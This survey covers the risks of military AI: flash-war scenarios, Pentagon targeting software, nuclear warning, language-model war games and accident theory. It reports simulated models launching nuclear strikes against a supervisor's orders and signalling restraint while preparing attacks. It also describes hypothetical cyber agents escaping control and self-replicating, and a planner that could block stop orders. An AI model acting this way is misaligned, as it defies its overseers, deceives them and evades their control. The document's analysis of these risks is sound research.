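*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an essay by three American officers in a National Defense University journal, gives the most detailed account of a flash war. It describes a fictional war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024. Both countries have software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions, but neither lets it fire weapons. China lets its software start preparations automatically, such as moving supplies.

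| Local time | Event in the story |
|---|---|
| 4:35 | A Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons aboard |
| 4:47 | American software reports Chinese cyber intrusions and automated military preparations |
| 5:05 | Chinese software reports heavier American military communications, while American leaders are discussing how to respond |
| 5:15 | American leaders follow their software's advice and order a show of force |
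| 5:20 | Chinese leaders, expecting an attack, approve a strike that their software has already planned |
| 5:20:07 | American software warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds, and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 6:24 | The fighting has stopped, and millions of people are dead |

The software works much as its designers intended, and its last forecast, that the nuclear exchange will stay limited and end the fighting, is correct. But each side's precautions look like preparations for an attack. Leaders approve every use of weapons, but they have only a few minutes and no other explanation of what is happening. Price and colleagues compare these leaders to drivers who follow a map application because it is usually right. Eckersley advises armed forces to avoid both this arrangement and full automation.

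Later versions give the machines more authority. In a scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments program "red lines" into their drone fleets. Crossing one line triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious line on the other side, and so on until almost everyone is dead.

### Where the comparison fails

All E-mini traders use one exchange and have accepted its rules, and the exchange can stop them all at once. Countries at war have no such authority over them, and nobody can cancel a clearly mistaken missile strike the next day. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that market crashes affect only money. These differences would make a flash war worse than a crash, but not more likely to start.

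Other differences make a flash war less likely. Traders can sell the same contract to one another many times in a minute, but a launcher can fire each missile only once, and ships and aircraft take hours to move into position. Suppose two automated systems are designed to respond to each other in proportion, but each overestimates the other's last move by 20 per cent (the figures are invented). After ten moves, the response is about six times (1.2¹⁰) the size of the original incident. This takes ten seconds if each move takes a second, but if each takes an hour, leaders have ten hours to notice and telephone one another. If both systems instead underestimate by 20 per cent, the response after ten moves is about a tenth the size of the original incident.

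The comparison is therefore closest for operations in which nothing heavy has to move. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast, summarises him as saying that cyberwarfare already happens at machine speed. Jamming can also be very fast, as can changes in alert status, such as Strategic Air Command's two-minute reaction to the false warnings of June 1980.

Leaders can also decline to respond, which gives the opponent nothing new to react to. In a market, by contrast, traders who withdraw make a crash worse because they take away the buyers who could stop it. After the false alert of November 1979, the known Soviet response was Brezhnev's protest to Carter. This is only one case, from a period when neither side's software reacted directly to the other's, but it shows that an alert on one side does not have to set off an alert on the other. Red lines written into software would remove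 the choice not to respond, while software that only made recommendations to leaders would preserve it, though perhaps not in full if they had five minutes to decide and distrusted the other side.

There is disagreement about how much speed matters. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, discusses this loop, a military model in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Critics say the model overemphasizes speed and is of little use in situations such as nuclear brinkmanship. Johnson thinks they misread it, since its author cared more about how commanders understand a situation than about speed. Even so, he argues that confining AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects, because even a minor clash can have large political consequences.

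Some recent simulations are relevant to part of the claim. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because the simulation's accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. The designers wrote that rule, so the result is not evidence of how often real accidents would escalate. The models also took turns, so the games tested how far they would escalate, not whether they would do so too fast for people to intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites an earlier study in which all five language models tested showed some escalation. A more direct test would connect two automated warning systems so that each reacted to the other's alerts, run them at different speeds and measure how often officers stopped the exchange in time.

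### A trading halt for armed forces

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a military circuit breaker that would automatically restrict AI systems once the intensity of a conflict passed a set threshold, giving commanders time to work out what was happening. But a real attack would also pass the threshold, so the restrictions would begin just when the defenders most needed their systems. An enemy who knew the threshold could trigger the halt on purpose and then attack. Faulty sensors could also trigger the halt or keep it from working. The exchange in Chicago avoided most of these problems because its pause applied to both buyers and sellers.

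Price and colleagues suggest agreed communication protocols that build delays into each step of an escalation, and software that recommends contacting the other side. They also raise the possibility of banning software that recommends strategic attacks, and of using inspections to enforce such limits. Inspection would be difficult because a country could change its software soon after the inspectors left.

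A delay can help even if only one side adopts it, because an exchange needs moves from both. In the example of ten one-second moves, each side makes five. If one side waited ten minutes before each of its moves, the exchange would take 50 minutes instead of ten seconds, however fast the other side was. Strategic Air Command accepted a small delay of this kind when it tightened its rules for alerting the bombers after June 1980. Delays suit alerts, deployments and retaliation much better than missile defence, where a Patriot crew that waited ten minutes would probably be too late to intercept the incoming missile.

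Rodriguez reports that Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers vital. In the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he said the important question was whether the United States, Russia and China could agree on any constraints at all. Eckersley thinks every country has a long-term interest in discussing how to avoid accidental escalation. Price and colleagues are less hopeful because they see the competition for faster algorithms as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by keeping its advantage whatever the other does. Both views may be right, since a country loses little by talking, but slowing down its systems could be dangerous if its opponent does not do the same.

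## AI in American military command, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon adopted AI as quickly as it could in 2025 and 2026, while analysts discussed how to build delays into military software. Most of the AI it has put into service helps staff analyse intelligence and choose targets in conventional war. It seems to be adopting AI more slowly for nuclear warning and command, though officials have disclosed much less about those areas.

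### Maven and the Iran campaign

The main system in service is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines intelligence and other data from many sources and speeds up the selection of targets. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Demand grew with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

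US Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that it generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite a book that puts Maven's pace at 5,000 targets in a single day.

These figures measure output, but not how many targets were wrong or how long anyone spent checking them. If a proper check took one person 30 minutes (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. If the software produced 5,000 targets a day, the same 63 people would have about six minutes to check each one. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster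 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) presents the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The deaths alone do not show that software was to blame, because planners working without software can also choose a school if their intelligence is wrong.

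Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Staff have fewer systems to learn, but a fault in Maven could now mislead many headquarters at once. Outsiders also now find it harder to learn who is responsible for the system. In November, after the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

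The language models in Maven have changed since the campaign began. Anthropic wanted contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and began moving its work to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael, who said in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, but this does not show whether either model makes fewer mistakes.

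Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. This protects the military if one company withdraws or falls behind, but bad data in Maven could still cause errors in the output of every model that used it.

### Trials, plans and nuclear systems

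Much of what the Pentagon has announced is not yet in service. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that deadline and by August had said nothing about the projects' progress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, but in December officials were still working out how to set it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

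Contractors sell AI software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for an attack, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. COA-GPT, a research system from 2024, drafts and revises whole operational plans within minutes. Everyday use is uneven. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, one official could not build agents or connect the models to an inbox. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems.

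General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, gave the clearest official statement on AI in nuclear forces when he addressed the Senate in March 2025. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes him as saying that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers warning as well as launch, but it does not specify how much of the analysis the human would see.

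In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, treats AI as already present in parts of the nuclear system. It lists eight kinds of use, from maintenance to advice for the president. The list includes message routing and the management of communication paths as possible uses, but names no system in service for either.

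AI for missile warning is in development. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

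AI could also influence nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear system. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting all its command networks includes linking them to NC3. An AI assessment from a conventional headquarters could then reach nuclear commanders as ordinary intelligence.

China and Russia do not publish figures like those for Maven, and the better evidence about them concerns hacking. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that Chinese and Russian units use language models to translate documents and sort stolen email, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025). Such use supports espionage and is weak evidence of how either country's commanders make decisions.

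### How AI could make a false warning more convincing

Agahi fears that AI-generated assessments could influence leaders in a crisis while leaving out important information or uncertainty. The table divides such a disaster into steps and gives the evidence for each.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false sign of attack enters the warning system | Observed | NORAD in 1979 and 1980; the Soviet alarm of 1983 |
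| AI combines it with other data and reports a probable attack | Assumed | Companies are developing such software, but there is no known case |
| The report omits doubts or political context | Tested in part | Language models often give false answers in laboratory tests |
| Officers accept the report | Observed elsewhere | Patriot crews trusted their software in 2003 |
| Leaders have only minutes to decide | Assumed | Missile flight times imply it, but no president has faced it |
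| Leaders order a strike | Assumed | No leader did so in any known false alarm |

The laboratory evidence for the third step is weak. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark, HalluLens, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, some models invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. But those models are now old, and they were answering from memory, whereas a warning system would work from live sensor data and might not contain a language model.

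Leaders can become overconfident even if the software makes no mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the odds of a real attack at a given moment are one to a million, and that a satellite or radar is 100 times as likely to report an attack when one is happening as when none is. If both report one independently, the odds rise to 10,000 to a million, or about 1 per cent. An AI system then analyses the same two reports and also indicates an attack. If leaders treat its output as a third independent source of the same quality, they will multiply the odds by 100 again and put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. The correct figure is still about 1 per cent, because the AI had no new information. A display that showed which sensors each assessment relied on would make this mistake easier to avoid.

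The same technology could expose a false alarm. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Simpler software can catch some faults, as NORAD's did after June 1980 by comparing outgoing messages with incoming data. AI is more useful where nobody can write a simple rule, such as for telling an unusual reflection of sunlight from a rocket engine. However, no country has ever launched a large nuclear attack on the United States, so developers would have to train and test the software on test launches, space launches and simulations.

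### Cyber agents that spread out of control

Dubber and Lazar are concerned with AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. The attack itself would be deliberate, but the state could lose control of the agent and cause damage it never wanted. In outline, the scenario has five steps:

1. **A state builds an agent that can attack another country's infrastructure on its own.** This was partly observed by 2025. AI tools existed for most of the separate tasks, but there was no public evidence of a complete agent in use.
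2. **The state releases the agent before testing it properly, or the agent escapes during development.** This is an assumption about how governments behave in an arms race.
3. **The agent copies itself to computers in many places, and its makers can no longer stop it.** This is also an assumption, although researchers have studied parts of the process in laboratories.
4. **The copies damage power, water or fuel supplies.** This is an assumption for AI agents. Simpler malicious programs have done great harm, and in 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage.
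5. **The damage continues because nobody can find every copy.** This is an assumption.

In 2025, AI agents' least developed ability was making their own decisions throughout a long, messy operation. They have since become much better at long tasks, so this limitation is probably smaller now.

WannaCry and NotPetya are the argument's best evidence, but they only partly support it. They show that a program can spread across the world without AI, but also that organisations can recover. Unlike the imagined agent, neither program could change its methods in response to the defenders.

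Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that such agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks use standard formats, which software can read more easily than it can interpret a battlefield. They also consider the objection that defenders would notice large models copying themselves, and reply that thieves have removed hundreds of gigabytes of data from well-protected companies without prompt detection. Those thefts show that monitoring has gaps, but they do not show that many copies of a large model could keep running unnoticed, since each would need a lot of computing power. Dubber and Lazar concede that spreading one model over distant computers would make it slow, but they expect engineers to overcome this.

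Ordinary optimisation could lead a military agent built to disrupt one country's services to spread through other countries' networks. If its makers gave no value to those countries' services, it would have a reason to spread whenever that improved its chances of success. Nobody has shown a military agent doing this.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because states could hide such programs and criminals would ignore it. They recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls and storing essential records offline. These measures cost money, but they would be useful even if nobody ever builds such an agent, because they would also help in an ordinary outage like Amazon's.

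### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each game, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack). All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most. Violent and nuclear actions were much rarer than peaceful ones.

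Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed the instructions or the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and ran ten games for each version. Each action had a score, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
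| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Even the best versions escalated somewhat by the last day. With no changes, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. With the instruction to think about de-escalation, they took none. This is encouraging, but those actions could all have come from only one or two games.

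Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can halve the escalation score with fewer than 50 words of instruction, but a careless or aggressive instruction might raise it as easily. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the score also omits whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered immediately might do very well on it.

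Other experiments suggest that the problem persisted in somewhat newer models. Fujimoto and Benz describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 such models, including some designed to reason at length. In simulations, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear war games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although models sometimes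 reduced the level of violence.

Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. Over all its games against other models, its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75 per cent with one. Judging from the published totals, these rates come from only four games without a deadline and eight with one, so the reversal is more informative than the exact percentages.

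These war games are poor evidence of how Maven or any other fielded system would behave. In a war game, a model acts as head of state and chooses from a list of options that includes nuclear attack. The models in Maven sort intelligence and propose targets, and people decide what to do with the results. A model may also act more boldly if it recognises the crisis as fictional, and the military's own versions have different instructions and data. But the experiments show that wording, settings and time limits can greatly change what a model recommends. The military would therefore need to test a planning tool with the instructions its staff will use, and again whenever the model changes.

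### The rules and whether they still apply

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest known version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must undergo realistic testing. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use.

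The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It covers weapons, so a decision-support system such as Maven falls largely outside it. It also exempts cyber capabilities, which would include the agents that Dubber and Lazar describe. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions, which suggests that the existing ones still applied then. The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command may give it a reason to do so.

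Testing requirements are weaker than the directive alone suggests. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The strategy also directed the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Thirty days may be enough to run standard tests on a model, but it is very little time to learn how officers behave when they use it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the demand for speed and listed reliability and control among its aims, but it did not assign them to an office or fund the work. Vincent notes that the government's decision to call AI "super intelligence" does not change existing regulations.

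In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The statement is part of an enacted law, but it does not specify how much of a warning assessment may come from software.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step with much work remaining. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and does not provide for inspections. Fujimoto and Benz explain why inspections would be difficult. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement would show what an AI system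 will do, or whether the person approving its advice has really considered it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

### Whether AI makes nuclear command safer

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning expect it to catch errors and give leaders more time. Suppose, hypothetically, that a president has ten minutes to decide and analysts need six of them to assess a warning. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the president has nine minutes instead of four to think and make telephone calls. But the president keeps the extra time only if no one else presses for a faster decision. Commanders might do so because an earlier decision would let more of their forces survive.

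A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slow decisions can reduce the danger because they leave room for diplomacy and restraint. This is a good reason not to judge a warning system by its speed alone, but a weaker reason to reject faster analysis, since leaders can still wait after they receive it. The larger problem is that fast, polished advice may make waiting seem unnecessary.

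Specialists at the meeting thought the risk depended heavily on the task, with less danger in research and more in advice about whether to use nuclear weapons. One proposal in the resulting document is to start with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance and searching for security flaws, and to stop those systems from gradually taking on more sensitive work. This seems sensible, but a maintenance system's reports can still affect which missiles or radars commanders believe are working.

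*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) considers future forces in which AI has replaced many officers and soldiers. Today a mistaken or illegal order has to pass through people who may refuse it. If AI systems carried out orders automatically, one hacked or faulty system at the top could misdirect much of the force. Torges proposes three protections borrowed from nuclear command: proof that an order is genuine, limits on how much of the force any one system can reach, and checks on the order itself. Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their authority, but are more likely to resist the third because it limits that authority.

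Researchers also disagree about whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one in the near term, because producing enough of them would be too expensive and difficult. They saw much greater danger in AI that affected nuclear weapons and their command systems. Dubber and Lazar also think physical weapons are limited, since they run out of fuel and ammunition, but they consider cyber agents the neglected danger, partly because governments already prefer to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions.

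The nuclear argument has more evidence than the cyber argument, which depends on several developments that nobody has yet observed together. Nuclear weapons exist, false warnings have occurred repeatedly, and a single wrong decision could kill millions of people. Governments' reluctance to let AI launch nuclear weapons is reassuring, but AI could still mislead a president who makes the decision personally, which is the danger Maas and colleagues describe.

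## What the cases share, where they differ and how safety engineers analyse them

The evidence on how automated command systems fail comes mostly from older and simpler machines, because no AI system is known to have misled a president about an attack.

| Accident | First fault | Did each part meet its specification? | Optimiser involved? | What was lost, and for how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
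| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A chip changed digits in a test message | No | No | True missile counts at two command posts; 18 minutes | The false numbers stopped, and officers ended the alert |
| ARPANET, October 1980 | Hardware lost two binary digits | No | Yes, but incidental | The whole network; about 4 hours | Engineers made every node ignore the bad reports |
| Patriot, 2003 | Broad missile criteria and a silent transponder; later, a false radar track | No for the Tornado; unclear for the F/A-18 | No | Three airmen and two aircraft; under two weeks | An order not to fire without permission |
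| Stock market, May 2010 | A large sale that ignored the price | Apparently yes | Partly | Normal share prices; about half an hour | Buyers returned after a five-second pause |
| Minuteman, October 2010 | A circuit card sat slightly out of its slot | No | No | Contact with 50 missiles; about 46 minutes | Crews shut down the faulty centre |
| GPS, January 2016 | Ground software used the wrong reference date | No | No | Correct civil time from 15 satellites; almost 14 hours | Operators uploaded correct data |
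| Amazon, October 2025 | A slow program replaced a new plan with an old one | Apparently yes | Nearly, but incidental | A database's address, then many services; 14½ hours | Engineers repaired the entry and cleared the backlogs |

Broken or badly fitted hardware started the failures at NORAD, on ARPANET and at the Minuteman base, and a faulty program started the GPS failure. But the parts that spread these failures mostly worked as designed. NORAD's lines delivered the false counts, ARPANET's nodes passed on every report that looked new, and routine uploads carried the wrong date to one satellite after another. No one has shown that any part broke in the market crash or the Amazon outage.

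Only the stock sale had a plainly bad objective, although Patriot's criteria had a similar flaw. Neither program searched for a high-scoring plan, so neither fully illustrates the argument from ordinary optimisation. ARPANET's routing before 1987 comes closer, but it only slowed the network.

These seven accidents are a poor sample for judging how often optimisers cause harm. Most of the systems did little optimising, and all of the accidents were sudden enough to attract attention. A planner that gradually starved a communications link of capacity would produce rising scores, which people seldom investigate.

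A smaller military accident fits the argument better. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, describes Navy aircraft that were transporting missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. It chose by position without checking whether the missile was live, and it had no rule against the swap. The accident meets all four premises, though on a very small scale. The handbook omits references by design, so the story is hard to check.

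### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in some systems. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the theory rests on two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when they follow sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a complex system, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that baffles the operators, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

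ARPANET was both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody had foreseen that three versions of one report could keep replacing one another, and a report reached every node in about a tenth of a second. NORAD's warning system was also complex, but in June 1980 it was more loosely coupled to the weapons. A warning led people to confer by telephone and ready bombers, which could wait on the ground. A policy of launching on warning would tighten that coupling.

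An odd combination of events caused a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, somebody had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite rose over the horizon. The attack still looked real when the operators rechecked their data, and NORAD realised that the alarm was false only when no explosion came.

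Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied to Perrow by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. People in such jobs cannot rely on trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to try again, as a researcher quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* pointed out. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the habits these organisations are supposed to share. Leaders make safety a high priority, independent channels back one another up, and the people closest to a danger have authority to act. Staff train continuously and learn from near misses.

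Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces, which had strict discipline, constant training and many backups. If the high-reliability researchers were right, these forces should have had an excellent safety record. Sagan instead found near-accidents that the public had not known about. He gives three reasons in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*. Adding safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others soon follow. People in the organisation also have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents.

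The clearest example of backups misleading operators is a Cold War incident described by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Strategic Air Command lost its links to NORAD and the early-warning radars all at once. The links used several supposedly independent routes, so it seemed that either an attack had begun or every route had failed by coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A bomber already flying near Thule, Greenland, then contacted the radar station there by radio and reported that there had been no attack. All the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado. Because they appeared independent, the loss of contact made an attack seem more likely than it would have with a single line, which could simply have broken.

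Some arithmetic shows when another backup stops helping. Suppose that each link has a 1 per cent chance of failing by itself on a given day, and that a shared cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling every link together (the figures are invented). The chance of losing all contact is then:

- with one link, about 1.1 per cent
- with two links, about 0.11 per cent
- with three links, about 0.10 per cent

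The second link cuts the risk to a tenth, but the third hardly changes it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. If the equipment that connects the third link has a 0.02 per cent chance of disabling all three, the total risk rises to 0.12 per cent, which is higher than with two links.

The cases support Sagan's argument that safeguards can contribute to failures. NORAD's continuous test message was a safeguard, and it carried the false missile counts. Amazon's spare programs made its collision possible. The standby arrangement for Patriot launchers turned an order to prepare into a launch.

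None of this shows that backups do more harm than good. Sagan later applied his argument to guards at nuclear plants, suggesting that extra guards could share the same errors, each guard might become less careful, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn points out, and Sagan acknowledges, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit, as the second link does in the calculation.

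Sagan's history did not settle the main dispute either. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the forces had performed worse than people knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Leveson and colleagues remark that a reader can take the near misses he describes as evidence of either luck or strong defences.

They also criticise both theories. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, and put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous. Both have had low accident rates, while mining, which he rated lower on both measures, has been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have partly inferred his ratings from the accident records they were meant to explain. The high-reliability researchers picked organisations because their records were good, so their studies cannot show that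 the organisations' shared habits caused those records. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept the coupling loose, by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving wide gaps between aircraft.

The carrier studies are also limited as a guide to nuclear command. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor may abort a landing, which works because aborting is almost always safe. Nuclear command has no equally safe way to stop during a real attack. Stopping a launch serves the demand that weapons never be used wrongly, at the expense of the demand that they always work when called upon.

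### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts by distinguishing reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but safety depends on how the parts work together. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander's legs, sensors and software all met their specifications, yet together they caused the engines to shut down 40 metres above the ground. When the legs extended, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected, and the software treated the signal as a landing.

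Leveson therefore treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an institution, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also needs a model of the process's current state, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. NORAD's staff believed they were sending harmless test messages because no display showed them what the other command posts received. The GPS operators also had no feedback of their own and learned from users that the time was wrong.

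Her method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The hypothetical planner that gives all its radio capacity to sensor feeds and none to a command link can serve as an example.

Engineers begin the analysis with losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders cannot accept. For the planner, these include an order that never reaches the forces and an attack that commanders learn about too late. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Designers must be able to influence it, so bad weather does not count. The planner has at least two hazards: the command link may have too little capacity to carry an order, or the sensor feeds may have too little to carry a warning. Engineers reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as that the command link must always be able to carry an order. A further constraint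 covers what must happen if that one is violated, such as detecting the shortage and restoring the link.

Analysts then draw the control loop. Officers control the planner by setting its rules and approving or rejecting its plans. The planner controls the radios by allocating capacity. Feedback should go from the radios to the planner and from the planner to the officers. Even this simple drawing shows that the planner receives no information about whether commanders need the link.

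Next, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe, look for causes and write a constraint for each. The table shows this analysis for the planner's allocation of capacity to the command link.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Possible cause | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The planner leaves the link without capacity when an order is waiting | No signal reports a waiting order | A waiting order must trigger restoration of the link |
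| The controller acts when it should not | The planner moves the link's capacity to the sensors during an operation | The score counts only sensor data | The link must keep a minimum capacity, with a margin |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner restores the link after the order has expired | The planner works from old measurements | Restoration must finish within a set number of seconds |
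| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The planner withdraws capacity halfway through a long order | The planner mistakes a pause for an idle link | The link must keep its capacity until the receiver confirms the order |

Analysts must also consider correct commands that never take effect. An officer's order to stop the planner would be lost if it travelled over the link that the planner had cut. Stop orders therefore need a route whose capacity the planner cannot reallocate. Analysts can identify this problem, which is also that of Hamilton's radio tower, without assuming that the software resists anyone. If they looked only for broken parts, they would miss nearly everything in the table.

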